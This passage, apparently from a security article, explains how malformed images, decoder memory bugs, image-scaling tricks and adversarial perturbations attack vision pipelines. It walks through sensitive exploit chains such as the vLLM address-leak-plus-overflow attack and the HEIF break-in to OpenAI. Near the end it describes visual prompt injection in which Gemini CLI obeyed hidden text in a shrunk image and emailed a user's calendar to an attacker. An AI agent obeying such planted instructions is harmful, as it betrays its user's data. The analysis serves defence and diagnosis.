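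The same thing can happen by accident. If labellers draw boxes around objects in a browser that rotates photographs according to their orientation tag, and the training software ignores the tag, the boxes end up in the wrong places.

### Different pictures, one cache key

A model can answer about the wrong picture even when the decoder works correctly. The model server vLLM stores data from images it has processed so that it can reuse the data if the same image arrives again. It recognises repeats by calculating a hash, a short value derived from the image, which it uses as the key to the stored data.

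According to Debian's *CVE-2025-46722*, vLLM versions from 0.7.0 until the fix in 0.9.0 calculated an image's hash from its raw pixel bytes alone, leaving out the width, height and mode (Pillow's term for the type of pixel). A greyscale picture of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 both have 3,000 bytes. If they have the same bytes in the same order, they get the same hash, and vLLM could use the stored data from one for a question about the other.

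Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* warns that an attacker could poison the cache in this way and cause inconsistent or unexpected output. Red Hat offers no suitable workaround, so operators have to update. CERT.dk's *CVE-2025-46722 (GCVE-0-2025-46722)* (2025) classes the flaw partly as an incomplete comparison, which fits because neither file has to be malformed.

The attacker has limited control, though. Two pictures that differ only in shape contain the same pixels in rows of different lengths, so if one looks like a dog, the other usually looks like a scrambled or repeated dog. Palette images might have given an attacker more freedom. Their pixel bytes are only positions in a list of colours, so two files with the same positions but different palettes would presumably have shared a key as well.

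### When one decoder disagrees with itself

A decoder with an out-of-bounds read can return different pictures from the same file on different occasions, because some of the output comes from whatever happens to be in memory. The notation D(b) is then incomplete. If m stands for the contents of the neighbouring memory, the decoder computes D(b, m), and the prediction becomes

f(T(D(b, m)))

NVD's *CVE-2026-32882* describes a flaw of this kind in libheif, the library for iPhone photographs. A HEIF file can define a picture as one image laid over another. The overlay's alpha values may have a different bit depth from its colours, for example 8 bits for alpha and 10 for colour. Affected versions of libheif used the row length of the colour data to locate values in the alpha data.

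In an overlay of 100 by 50 pixels, each row has 100 bytes of alpha and 200 bytes of 10-bit colour, ignoring padding. libheif moved forward 200 bytes for every row of alpha, so it used only every second row, ran out of data halfway down the picture, and then read whatever came next in memory. Padding delays this in practice. Intruder's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026) reports that libheif reads up to 3,123 bytes past the end of the alpha data for a picture of this size.

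libheif treated the extra bytes as transparency. A 0 would leave the lower image visible at that pixel, and a 255 would cover it. The decoded picture could therefore contain traces of other data from the program's memory, possibly including someone else's upload. Version 1.22.0 fixed the flaw. The advisory calls the file "crafted" but doesn't establish that it breaks a rule of the format, so it may be well formed.

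An earlier bug in the same libheif function was easier to notice. OSV's *CVE-2025-68431* (2025) describes an overlay that made libheif calculate a negative row length. Its severity rating lists a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality, which fits a crash rather than a leak. A crash alerts the operator, whereas a picture containing leftover memory is passed to the model as usual.

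Pillow has had related problems. Version 13.0.0 fixed a memory bug that the maintainers rated critical. The release notes, as quoted by The Hacker News, describe it as stale image data reused after a mode change. A mode change might be a conversion from colour to greyscale. The article doesn't report a wrong prediction, but a program that reuses old pixel data could presumably give a model part of an earlier picture.

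How a program opens a file can also affect the result. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3493* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds read in Pillow's support for McIdas AREA, a format for weather satellite images. It occurs when a program opens the picture by filename, because Pillow then uses the file's bytes directly as pixel memory and takes the spacing between rows from the file. Pillow runs different code when a program decodes an upload directly from memory, so a test on saved files may give a different result from the live service.

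Leftover memory can also enter a picture when a program saves it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3494* (2026) reports that Pillow could copy up to about 57 kilobytes of neighbouring memory into a black-and-white picture saved in the compressed form of TGA, an old graphics format. Few vision pipelines save TGA files, but many re-save uploads in another format before using them.

None of these advisories demonstrates a changed label. A label could change if enough pixels depended on m, but the failure would be hard to reproduce because an engineer who decodes the same file the next day may get a normal picture. Decoding every file twice and comparing the results wouldn't reliably reveal the problem, since the same leftover data may still be in memory the second time. Without some influence over m, an attacker can't choose which wrong label the system produces or count on getting it again.

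The leaked bytes are probably more useful to an attacker than a wrong label. Hacktron warns that flaws in HEIF libraries can expose other users' data and environment variables, the settings where many servers keep their passwords, even if the attacker can't yet run code on the machine.

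## From a crafted image to control of a server

Many decoder flaws let an attacker crash a program, but only some let the attacker run commands on the machine. To run commands, an attacker normally has to control what the program writes and where, and has to know where something useful lies in memory. Leaked memory is valuable partly because it can contain such addresses.

### What an attacker needs beyond a crash

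An overflow of random bytes usually just crashes the program. To do more, attackers would like "write-what-where", which Yibelo defines as the ability to choose both the data written and its destination in memory. A heap buffer overflow usually lets them choose only the data, which comes from the file and always goes just past the end of the buffer. An attacker therefore has to get the program to place the buffer next to something worth overwriting.

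A common target is a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of code the program will run later. If the attacker replaces that address, the program jumps to an address the attacker chose the next time it uses the pointer. Operating systems normally prevent data on the heap from running as code, so the attacker can't put instructions in the picture and jump to them. Attackers usually get around this by jumping to code that the program has already loaded, such as a function in the standard C library that runs a command. To do this, they need the function's address, which ASLR makes unpredictable.

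One of the Pillow flaws from 2026 was an overflow that occurred when saving compressed TIFF files. According to The Hacker News, the people who reported it could crash the process with this flaw alone, but they achieved code execution only by combining it with a second weakness.

Attackers often still need a way to leak memory addresses. Tiron, of the security company FORTBRIDGE, attacked WordPress, the widely used website software, through libheif, the library for iPhone photographs (*WordPress libheif RCE*, 2026). The decoded picture contained leftover memory, and the site returned the picture to Tiron, who could read addresses from its pixels. A heap overflow then let Tiron run commands.

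This demonstration used particular versions of Ubuntu and Debian. On other versions, the same files might only crash the server, because its memory would be laid out differently. The method also requires a service that returns pixels, such as one that edits pictures or makes thumbnails, because a classifier that returns only the word "dog" reveals far less about the server's memory.

### vLLM: an address in an error message

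The best-documented case in software built to run AI models is CVE-2026-22778 in the model server vLLM. It combines a memory address leak with an overflow. If someone sends vLLM a file that Pillow can't recognise as an image, such as a text file saved with a .jpg extension, Pillow raises an error. The error message includes Python's standard description of the object that holds the file, which gives the object's address in memory. vLLM sent this message back to whoever had made the request.

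The leaked address is in the heap, but the attacker needs the address of a function in the C library. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that the leaked address comes before the C library in memory, so it narrows down where the library can be. This reduces the number of guesses from about 4 billion to about 8, the figures that NVD gives.

Suppose a wrong guess crashes the server and reloading the model takes five minutes. Each restart changes the program's addresses, so the attacker has to send another invalid image to leak a new one. With a one-in-eight chance per attempt, the attack takes eight attempts on average, or about 40 minutes, though that many crashes might alert whoever runs the server. If vLLM hadn't leaked the address, the chance would have been one in 4 billion and the average time nearly 40,000 years, so ASLR would have stopped the attack in practice.

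The overflow is in a decoder for JPEG 2000. vLLM decodes video with OpenCV, which ships with a copy of FFmpeg, and FFmpeg can decode videos whose frames are JPEG 2000 pictures. These pictures can store brightness and colour in separate channels. People see less detail in colour than in brightness, so the colour channels are often smaller, and the decoder reserves a smaller buffer for each of them.

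The file also contains a short list that identifies the channels. According to OX Security, the decoder followed this list without checking that each channel fitted its buffer, so a file could label the channels wrongly and make the decoder write the brightness data into a colour buffer. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, brightness takes 2,073,600 bytes at one byte per pixel. A colour channel with half the width and half the height takes 518,400. If the decoder writes the brightness data into the buffer for that colour channel, 1,555,200 bytes go past the end.

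The attacker chooses the image's dimensions and channel order, and so can control how far the overflow reaches and what it overwrites. OX Security describes the last step as replacing a function pointer so that the program calls a C library function that runs a command.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, describes the final step as sending the server the address of a malicious video. The overflow is a flaw in image decoding, because each frame of the video is a JPEG 2000 picture, but the full attack does not affect servers that don't run a video model, such as those that serve only a model for still images.

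If a server did run a video model, anyone who could reach it over the network could try the attack, because a default installation of vLLM requires no password or key. Turning on the key requirement didn't help, because one of the server's routes processed requests before checking the key. The flaw affects versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. A successful attacker would have the permissions of the server process, which typically include reading the model's files and the pictures and questions that other people send.

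The title of OX Security's article refers to millions of AI servers, but the only evidence the article gives is a figure of more than 3 million downloads a month. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, and many vLLM servers don't run video models, so the number of exposed machines was probably much smaller.

Version 0.14.1 removes addresses from the error messages, and vLLM's developers also moved to a version of OpenCV without the overflow. The first repair was incomplete. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), the developers added a function on 9 January that removes addresses from replies, and applied it to the routes that follow OpenAI's request format. Six days later they added a route that follows Anthropic's format but didn't use the function there, so an invalid image sent to that route again produced a heap address. Two more additions, in March and May,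 also didn't use the function.

The database lists versions up to 0.23.0 as affected and rates the second flaw 5.3. The lower score makes sense because a leak alone doesn't give an attacker control of a server. The attacker would also need a new overflow, which is plausible on a machine with an old version of Pillow, and vLLM's requirements allow old versions.

OSV also places the original overflow in OpenJPEG's library, whereas GitLab and OX Security place it in OpenCV and FFmpeg, which are separate software that can decode the same format. OX Security's account is more convincing because it traces how a video passes through OpenCV to FFmpeg and identifies the change that replaced OpenCV. An operator who updated only OpenJPEG might have left the flaw in place.

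The attack is best classed as a laboratory demonstration, because none of these accounts describes anyone using it on somebody else's server. The advisory does support its claim of code execution with more than a crash, since it includes an example of what to overwrite on the heap.

### FlashPix: opening the file is enough

The FlashPix flaw in Pillow needed fewer steps. According to The Hacker News, someone showed that a single call to Pillow's function for opening an image could run a command of the attacker's choice. The cause was an overflow when Pillow decoded JPEG data inside a FlashPix file. Pillow's developers gave the flaw their highest severity rating and fixed it in version 13.0.0, released on 16 October 2026.

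In this case, the attack would happen when a program opens the file, before it decides whether to decode the pixels. Developers often treat opening a file as harmless, and a program may do it just to find an upload's format and size. A rule about file extensions would not help, because Pillow recognises FlashPix by its content.

The attack worked only if a separate package, olefile, was installed. FlashPix stores its data in the same kind of container as old Microsoft Office documents, and Pillow uses olefile to read it. Pillow doesn't install olefile by default, so a simple image classifier may well lack it. A system that reads Office documents as well as pictures is more likely to have it, perhaps because another package requires it.

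OX Security estimates that Pillow is downloaded about 436 million times a month. The same caution applies to that figure as to vLLM's, and nobody has published a count of machines that have both packages. The demonstration shows that code execution was possible with one file, but The Hacker News doesn't report how reliably the attack worked or which protections were switched on.

### HEIF Heist: from a forum upload to OpenAI's code

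Researchers ran the attacks described so far on their own machines. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron used a crafted image against a live service and ended up with access to OpenAI's internal code.

In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe getting in through OpenAI's help forum, which runs on Discourse, a common program for online forums. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts (single sign-on). The researchers suspected that whoever controlled the forum could use this connection to get into other OpenAI services.

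On 23 July the researchers began studying how Discourse handles uploaded pictures. Discourse normally checks uploads with a small library called FastImage, but FastImage can't read HEIF files, so Discourse passed them to ImageMagick, which used libheif to convert them. A stranger's file therefore went straight to a complicated C++ decoder. The researchers gave a copy of Discourse's software to an AI model, which found that Discourse's version of libheif lacked some security fixes. Without those fixes, libheif had a heap buffer overflow that the researchers could use to read and write memory outside the buffer.

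Events then moved quickly. All times are in UTC on 25 July.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers run code on the forum's server and gain administrator access |
| 08:00–10:00 | They send a report to OpenAI's bug bounty programme |
| 13:30–15:30 | They enter employees' accounts, open a harmless pull request in OpenAI's internal repository, and stop testing |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side of the problem |

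A pull request is a proposed change to code. The researchers created theirs through an employee's account for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the employee had connected to GitHub, where the code is stored. They chose a pull request because it proved they had access without requiring them to read anything confidential.

The image file gave them only the forum's server. They then used a mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on to get into employees' accounts, and the connection between Codex and GitHub to get from those accounts to the code. With a sound login system, the same file would still have given them the forum, but probably not the repository. The sign-on mistake, though, was of little use to them until they controlled a site that OpenAI's login system trusted.

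The account is first-hand and detailed, and OpenAI's response supports the main points. OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid $6,500, which it says was for the flaw on its own side and not for the actions against Discourse, which hosted the forum. OpenAI also says its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing on the forum, so the break-in was not an authorised test. The researchers reported it within hours and apparently did no damage, but they also entered the employees' accounts after sending their first report, which many companies would consider going too far.

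The flaw in libheif was not new either. Cornelißen (2026) identifies it as CVE-2026-32882 in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, a German article that compares the researchers' account with the official advisories. The CVE entry had been public since 19 May, and libheif 1.22.0 fixed the flaw. Discourse's software was based on Debian, a version of Linux that tends to keep older releases of a library and copy security fixes into them. But at the time of the attack, Debian 12 and 13 still shipped vulnerable copies.

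This identification may be incomplete. CVE-2026-32882 is the out-of-bounds read in overlays, which can leak an address but can't overwrite a function pointer. But rootxharsh and colleagues say they could also write to memory, so either the public entry understates the flaw or the attack also relied on another missing fix. They mention several missing fixes and note that libheif's developers had changed the vulnerable code the year before, which makes the second explanation more likely.

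### The wider claims

After the forum, Hacktron looked for other services that used the same library, and named the whole investigation HEIF Heist. The table lists its main claims and the evidence its website links to.

| Target | Claim | Linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | code execution by a logged-in user | Discourse's security advisory |
| Next.js, a framework for websites | code execution without logging in | announcement of a security release |
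| GitHub Enterprise | code execution by a logged-in user | GitHub's release notes |
| Meta's main products | code execution through an upload | an advisory from the libheif project |
| Slack | code execution that could leak files | a short video |

The first three are well supported, because the makers of the software published fixes. For Next.js, The Hacker News' *Next.js Patches Critical AVIF and Windows Flaws Enabling Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) also reports that one of two critical flaws affected sites that had turned on AVIF image optimisation. The claims about Meta and Slack depend more on Hacktron's own account. An advisory from libheif confirms that the library had a flaw, but not that anyone could run code at Meta.

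Hacktron also sells security services, so it has a reason to present its results dramatically, but it is open about how hard the attacks were. An attacker has to send test files and watch the response to work out which version of libheif a service runs, then build a file for that version. Some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. An AI model reduced the work to between one and three days per target. Many companies don't watch for failed image conversions, so they could miss even thousands of strange uploads from one account.

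### Vision systems that use libheif

OpenAI's forum converted images for people to view, without using a model. Whether the case matters for computer vision depends on which vision pipelines load the same library.

The standard versions of Pillow and OpenCV don't use libheif and can't open HEIC, the variety of HEIF that iPhones produce. But a service that accepts photographs from phones may need to open HEIC, and Python programs usually add support for it through pillow-heif, a plug-in that contains libheif. Once a program has registered the plug-in, Pillow's ordinary function for opening images also accepts HEIC, so the code that handles uploads doesn't have to change. Torchvision's function for HEIC files relies on an add-on package that also uses libheif.

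libheif can also run on a server that processes images before they reach the model. Hacktron names ImageMagick, libvips and Sharp as the programs that most often bring libheif into a service, and websites use all three to shrink or convert uploads. A company might convert every HEIC photograph to JPEG on its web server and send only the JPEG to the model, so the server that runs the model would never open a HEIF file. But an attacker who took over the web server could still read every picture sent to the model, or replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat.

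vLLM's list of dependencies doesn't include pillow-heif. A standard vLLM server therefore probably wasn't open to the HEIF Heist attacks, although an operator could have added the plug-in or put ImageMagick in front of it.

### Spies and phones

People have used flaws in image decoders for real attacks, but the known victims were mostly phone users. Hacktron cites two precedents, both attacks on iPhones by the Israeli company NSO Group. In 2021, NSO's spyware reached iPhones through an attack called ForcedEntry, which used PDFs with names ending in .gif. In September 2023, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found the second attack on the iPhone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation in Washington. It exploited a flaw in libwebp using malicious images sent as message attachments, and the victim didn't have to tap anything.

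Two further cases date from 2025. In August, Apple fixed an out-of-bounds write in ImageIO, the part of its systems that decodes pictures, and warned that someone might have used the flaw in a sophisticated attack on particular people. In November, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described LANDFALL, spyware that had reached Samsung phones through crafted DNG files, a format for unprocessed photographs. Samsung had fixed the underlying flaw in April. The evidence is stronger for the Samsung case because the researchers had the malicious files, whereas Apple gave few details.

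Phones suit this kind of attack. A messaging app may decode a picture as soon as it arrives, and governments will pay a great deal for the messages, location and contacts on one person's phone. The exploit's developers can also buy the same model of phone and test on it until the exploit works, whereas an attacker who targets a company's server usually has to determine remotely what software it runs.

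The libwebp case is the closest to computer vision because attackers had a working exploit for code that thousands of vision pipelines also contained. An iPhone exploit needs many changes to work on a Linux server, but attackers had already done the hardest part, finding the flaw. Apple's and Samsung's decoders, by contrast, run on those companies' own devices, not on typical servers.

### Attacks on deployed vision models

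None of the cases above is a confirmed attack by criminals or spies on a deployed vision model. For vLLM, MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists exploitation as "none" and states that an attacker could automate the attack. That assessment dates from 3 February, one day after the flaw became public, so it doesn't cover anything that happened later. The Hacker News reported on 23 October, a week after Pillow 13.0.0 was released, that none of the flaws fixed in that version was known to be under attack.

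Such attacks would be hard to spot. A failed attempt looks like a crash caused by an accidentally damaged picture. Many services delete uploads after processing them, so the file may be gone before anyone investigates. Attackers who succeed have good reason to avoid detection, especially if they want passwords, other people's pictures or free use of expensive processors.

Even a company that discovered a break-in might not describe it as an attack on a vision system. Its investigators would find that the attacker got in through Pillow or ImageMagick, and would probably record the incident as a compromised web server that happened to be running a model.

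## How malformed files differ from adversarial perturbations

A malformed file can make a vision system label a dog as a cat, and so can an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to the pixels of a file that every program decodes correctly. A wrong label in a log doesn't show which of the two caused it. Whoever fixes the problem needs to know, because updating the decoder won't stop a perturbation and retraining the model won't repair a faulty decoder.

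### What an adversarial perturbation is

Let x be the array of pixel values that the model f receives, and suppose f labels it correctly. An adversarial perturbation is an array r of the same shape for which

f(x + r) ≠ f(x), with every value in r between −ε and ε

Researchers often set ε, the limit on how much each pixel value can change, to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A value of 120 can then become anything from 112 to 128, and the altered picture x′ = x + r looks the same as the original to a person. If the picture already has the size that the model expects, the attacker can save x′ as an ordinary PNG. The decoder correctly returns exactly x′, but the model's output is wrong.

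Random noise within the same limit rarely changes a label, so the attacker has to calculate r. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) describe the main methods in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*. One of the simplest, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moves every value by the full ε in that direction.

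A toy model shows why adversarial perturbations work. Suppose the model multiplies each of its 150,528 input values, scaled between 0 and 1, by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, then adds up the results. Changing one value by 8/255 moves the total by only 0.00003. But if an attacker changes every value by that amount and chooses the sign of each change to match its weight, the total moves by about 4.7, which may well turn "dog" into "cat". With random signs, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.01. Real networks are much more complicated, but small changes can add up in them in a similar way.

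The gradient method requires a copy of the model. Attackers without one can send the system many slightly different pictures and use the confidence scores, or the labels alone, to find a perturbation. They can also calculate the perturbation on a similar model and hope that it works on the target system.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) defines adversarial examples more loosely, as inputs supplied at test time that are intended to make the model err, whether or not they are close to an ordinary picture. A malformed file could arguably qualify, although a model that finds no face in a damaged picture hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The narrower definition avoids the question of whether that result counts as an error.

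### Where the two attacks differ

| | Adversarial perturbation | Malformed file |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | pixel values | fields or compressed data in the file |
| What goes wrong | the model f | the decoder D |
| What the attacker must know | the model, a similar model, or its answers to many queries | the decoder, and usually its version |
| Effect on other models | sometimes the same error | the same damage behind the same decoder |
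| Works through a camera | yes, with a suitable design | no |
| Possible results | a wrong answer | a wrong answer, a crash, leaked memory, code execution |
| Effect of a software patch | none, or partial | ends the attack |

An attacker who doesn't know the model can predict the effect of a malformed file better than that of an adversarial perturbation, because a perturbation that fools one classifier may not fool another.

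Adversarial perturbations have the advantage when the detector's input comes from a camera. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) developed a physical patch for hiding faces from detectors whose internals the attacker can't see. Such a patch changes a few pixels a lot, so it exceeds the limit ε above, but it fits other definitions of an adversarial perturbation, which limit the number of altered pixels instead. Stevens and colleagues hid a face from OpenCV with a malformed JPEG. If someone printed that JPEG from software that shows the face and held the print up to a camera, the camera would write a new, well-formed file, and the detector would find the face.

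### A test by re-encoding

An engineer can usually tell the two attacks apart by re-encoding the suspect file and submitting the result to the same pipeline. The engineer opens the file with a trusted decoder, such as an up-to-date one from a different library, and saves the pixels as a PNG without transparency or metadata. A JPEG is unsuitable because its compression would alter the pixels. The file might also attack the trusted decoder, so the re-encoding should be done on an isolated machine.

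If the pipeline reads plain PNGs correctly, the test replaces f(T(D(b))) with

f(T(D*(b)))

If the failure persists, its cause is in the pixels. If it vanishes, the cause was in the file.

When adversarial pixel noise is saved in a PNG, the wrong label persists across sound decoders because they all return the same pixels. JPEG decoders can return slightly different pixels, as *SysNoise* measured, so a wrong label that depends on tiny changes may not survive a change of decoder.

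The label of a harmless photograph can also change this way. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes running one classifier on the same photographs on five phones. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones produced one set of results, and the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones produced another. Checksums of the decoded JPEGs showed the same split. A failure that vanishes therefore doesn't prove that the file was malformed, so the engineer should also compare D(b) with D*(b). A difference of a level or two in pixel values suggests rounding, while a missing half of the picture suggests a malformed file or a bug.

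For the face-detection JPEG, the result depends on whether the trusted decoder has the same bug as OpenCV. Google Photos showed the face clearly, so decoding the file with Google's decoder and saving the picture as a PNG would presumably let the detector find the face, which would suggest that the file was at fault. If the decoder had OpenCV's bug, the PNG would contain the damaged picture, the detector would miss the face again, and the engineer would wrongly blame the pixels instead of the file.

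Decoding an image with a trusted decoder and saving it as a new PNG may or may not remove the failure caused by a transparency attack such as AlphaDog, which shows a person a cat and a model a husky. If the decoder discards the transparency channel, as 98 of the 100 systems that Xia and Chen examined did, the new PNG contains the husky and the failure persists. If it blends the picture with white, the new PNG contains the cat and the failure disappears. If it blends the picture with the dark grey of Windows 10 Photos (about 0.25 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white), a pixel meant to be light grey at 0.7 comes out at 0.2, and the model might give a third answer. The engineer should use the background on the person's screen, because the complaint is that the model's answer doesn't match what that person saw.

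How an attacker makes a file doesn't reliably show whether it is a malformed file or an adversarial perturbation. In *Transparency Attacks*, McKee and Noever (2024) adjusted the transparency values step by step until the blended picture matched the one intended for people. This kind of optimisation is common for perturbations, but theirs didn't involve the model, and they contrast their method with attacks that modify pixel values. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends transparency attacks to video, again without access to the model.

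### Image-scaling attacks

In an image-scaling attack, the file is valid and every decoder returns the right pixels, but the picture changes when the pipeline shrinks it. Qixue Xiao and Kang Li, two of the researchers who found the OpenCV palette bug, helped discover this attack. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a picture of 672 by 224 pixels that looked like a sheep but became a wolf when a classifier's software shrank it to 224 by 224. Baidu's commercial service labelled one such picture "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

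The attack works because some scaling methods use very few of the original pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one original pixel for each pixel of the small picture and discards the rest. When it shrinks the 4,000 by 3,000 photograph of the dog to 224 by 224, it uses 50,176 of 12 million pixels, or about 0.4%. An attacker can replace those pixels with the pixels of a 224 by 224 picture of a wolf. At full size they are isolated specks, so a person still sees the dog.

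Other methods combine several neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to calculate the changes. If S is the picture for people, W the hidden picture and A the attack picture, the attacker looks for the A that

minimises ‖A − S‖², with scale(A) within ε of W at every pixel

Here ε limits the error in the hidden picture. The model f doesn't appear in the formula, which is the main difference from an adversarial perturbation.

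The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size. Xiao, Chen and colleagues used 150 test pictures to work these out for four commercial services. Each test picture hid four others, such as a zebra and a rat, and each hidden picture appeared only under one combination of size, library and method, so they could infer a service's settings from the label it returned. They then hid a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one as a sheep or goat, while the results from Microsoft's Azure were less clear-cut.

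The next year, Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to two numbers. The scaling ratio β is the original width divided by the new width, and the kernel width σ is the number of original pixels, in each direction, that the method combines into one. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

(σ/β)²

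When an image is shrunk by a ratio (β) of 4, nearest-neighbour scaling (kernel width σ = 1) uses 6% of its pixels and the usual bilinear method (σ = 2) uses 25%. At 25%, the hidden picture starts to show. Bicubic scaling (σ = 4) uses every pixel, and the attack fails. Larger originals help the attacker because β grows and σ often doesn't.

Scaling methods with the same name can behave differently across libraries. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the kernel width σ fixed for bilinear and bicubic scaling, whereas Pillow increased it with the scaling ratio β. They showed attack images to 36 people. At ratios above 5, the participants missed most of the attacks made for OpenCV and TensorFlow, but always spotted the hidden image in those made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

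Re-encoding an image at full size doesn't remove an image-scaling attack, so the test correctly places the attack in the pixels. But the model isn't at fault, because the scaled image it receives shows a wolf and it labels that image "wolf". The engineer can find the cause by replacing one part of the pipeline at a time. The table lists the expected results.

| Attack | New decoder | New scaling method | New model |
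|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | persists | may weaken | may vanish |
| Face-detection JPEG | vanishes, unless the bug is the same | persists | probably persists |
| Transparency | depends on the background | persists | persists |
| Image scaling | persists | vanishes if the method averages all pixels | persists |

Whether the scaling attack is an adversarial perturbation depends on what counts as the model. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) treats scaling and classification as one function F, and defines a high-resolution adversarial example as a picture that looks like the original but gets a different label from F. The sheep-wolf image fits that definition, but not the definition for the classifier f alone, because f receives a completely different picture. Treating f alone as the model is more useful for repairs because, as Quiring and colleagues note,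 scaling methods are simple enough to analyse completely, while learned models are still hard to analyse.

Many newer models accept pictures of various sizes, but the software around them may still shrink large ones. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes hiding text that becomes visible when a picture is shrunk. A user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which followed the hidden instructions and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material a model processes, and it relied on a setting that approved every action automatically. The attack also worked on several other products, including Google Assistant and Genspark, but the researchers first had to identify each system's scaling method with test patterns such as checkerboards.

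Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, hide text differently, using an image generator to draw scenes, such as dense foliage, whose texture forms letters. An attack counts as successful if a model doesn't report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but does at 64 by 64. The success rate averaged 58.75% across four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128 and 6.85% at 224 by 224, so the attack is weak at the sizes most systems use. In a test with web-browsing agents, only about 4% of attempts changed what the agent did.

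Replacing the scaling method probably wouldn't prevent this version of the attack, because the letters are large shapes, which a good scaling method preserves. The decoder and the scaling method both work correctly, and the model reads text that is in the image.

### Are file attacks "strictly more powerful"?

Stevens and colleagues claim that implementation bugs allow "strictly more powerful" attacks than the classic techniques of adversarial machine learning. Taken literally, this means an attacker who exploits a bug can do everything that an attacker who uses perturbations can, and more. Their three reasons are that the attack doesn't depend on the learned model, that it succeeds on the first attempt, and that it can alter data from other people's inputs.

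An attack that uses a malformed file doesn't depend on the model, which is an advantage against a company that keeps its model private but uses a public image library. The attack does depend on the decoder and may fail on a different version, which is why Hacktron first had to identify each service's version of libheif. Scaling and transparency attacks don't depend on the model either, and they don't require a bug in the software.

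A malformed file that works on the first attempt may still take long preparation, as the face-detection JPEG did with its long fuzzing run. An attacker with a copy of the model can also prepare a perturbation in private and succeed with the first picture sent. The JPEG does have a clear advantage over perturbations made without a copy of the model. Those require querying the live system, and many strange requests might give the attacker away. Attacks that corrupt memory are less dependable than the JPEG, as the guesswork in the vLLM attack shows.

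The third reason is the most persuasive, and the corrupted archive that altered other people's samples in Malheur supports it. A perturbation normally affects only the picture that contains it, because a classifier with fixed weights processes each picture separately.

An adversarial perturbation in one picture can sometimes change a model's results for other pictures. This can happen in systems that use test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to each batch of new pictures, partly by subtracting the batch's average from the numbers inside the network. If one of these numbers is 10 for each of 20 pictures, an attacker who raises it to 50 in one picture moves the average from 10 to 12, which shifts the result for the other 19. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) used this to make models mislabel a chosen, unaltered picture.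 When malicious pictures made up 5% of the batch, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs. But the attacker knew the model's weights and could see the other pictures in the batch, and few outsiders would have that access.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a similar effect without any memory corruption, despite its title. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of input to a few of its subnetworks, and some implementations limit how much each subnetwork accepts from a batch. An attacker's queries can use up that capacity and so change the answers to other people's queries.

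Both papers appeared years after Stevens and colleagues made their claim, and neither applies to an ordinary image classifier, so the group's third reason holds for most vision systems but not all.

A malformed file is a stronger attack than an adversarial perturbation if the system accepts files from strangers and its decoder has a flaw that allows code execution. The attacker can then make the system return any label, and do much else besides. A malformed file achieves nothing if the attacker controls only the scene in front of a camera, or if the operator has fixed the bug, but a perturbation can work in both cases.

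Elsewhere in the same paper, Stevens and colleagues describe implementation bugs in a way that fits the evidence better, as an "orthogonal attack vector", meaning a separate route to the same target.

### Combining the two

Attackers can combine perturbations with weaknesses elsewhere in the pipeline, and the best evidence again involves scaling. Gao and colleagues hid a perturbation, rather than a whole second picture, in the pixels that matter most to the scaling method, which requires less change to the image because the perturbation is faint. Their method picks noise at the model's input size, then works out which change to the full-size picture would produce it. This improved two existing attacks that use only the system's labels, making the changes less visible for the same number of queries. It also got past four of five defences designed to stop scaling attacks.

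*Chameleon* (2025) takes a similar approach with hidden instructions, adjusting each picture according to the target model's responses. It reports a success rate of 84.5%, against 32.1% for pictures that aren't adjusted. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes how scaling can also hide tampering with training pictures from anyone who checks them at full size.

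None of the attacks in these papers puts an adversarial perturbation in a malformed file. An attacker who can make the decoder output any picture often doesn't need one, because they can output an ordinary picture of whatever they want the model to report, such as a husky. A perturbation might help if the bug gives control over only a small part of the picture. People wouldn't see that part as the decoder renders it, so the changes wouldn't need to be faint.

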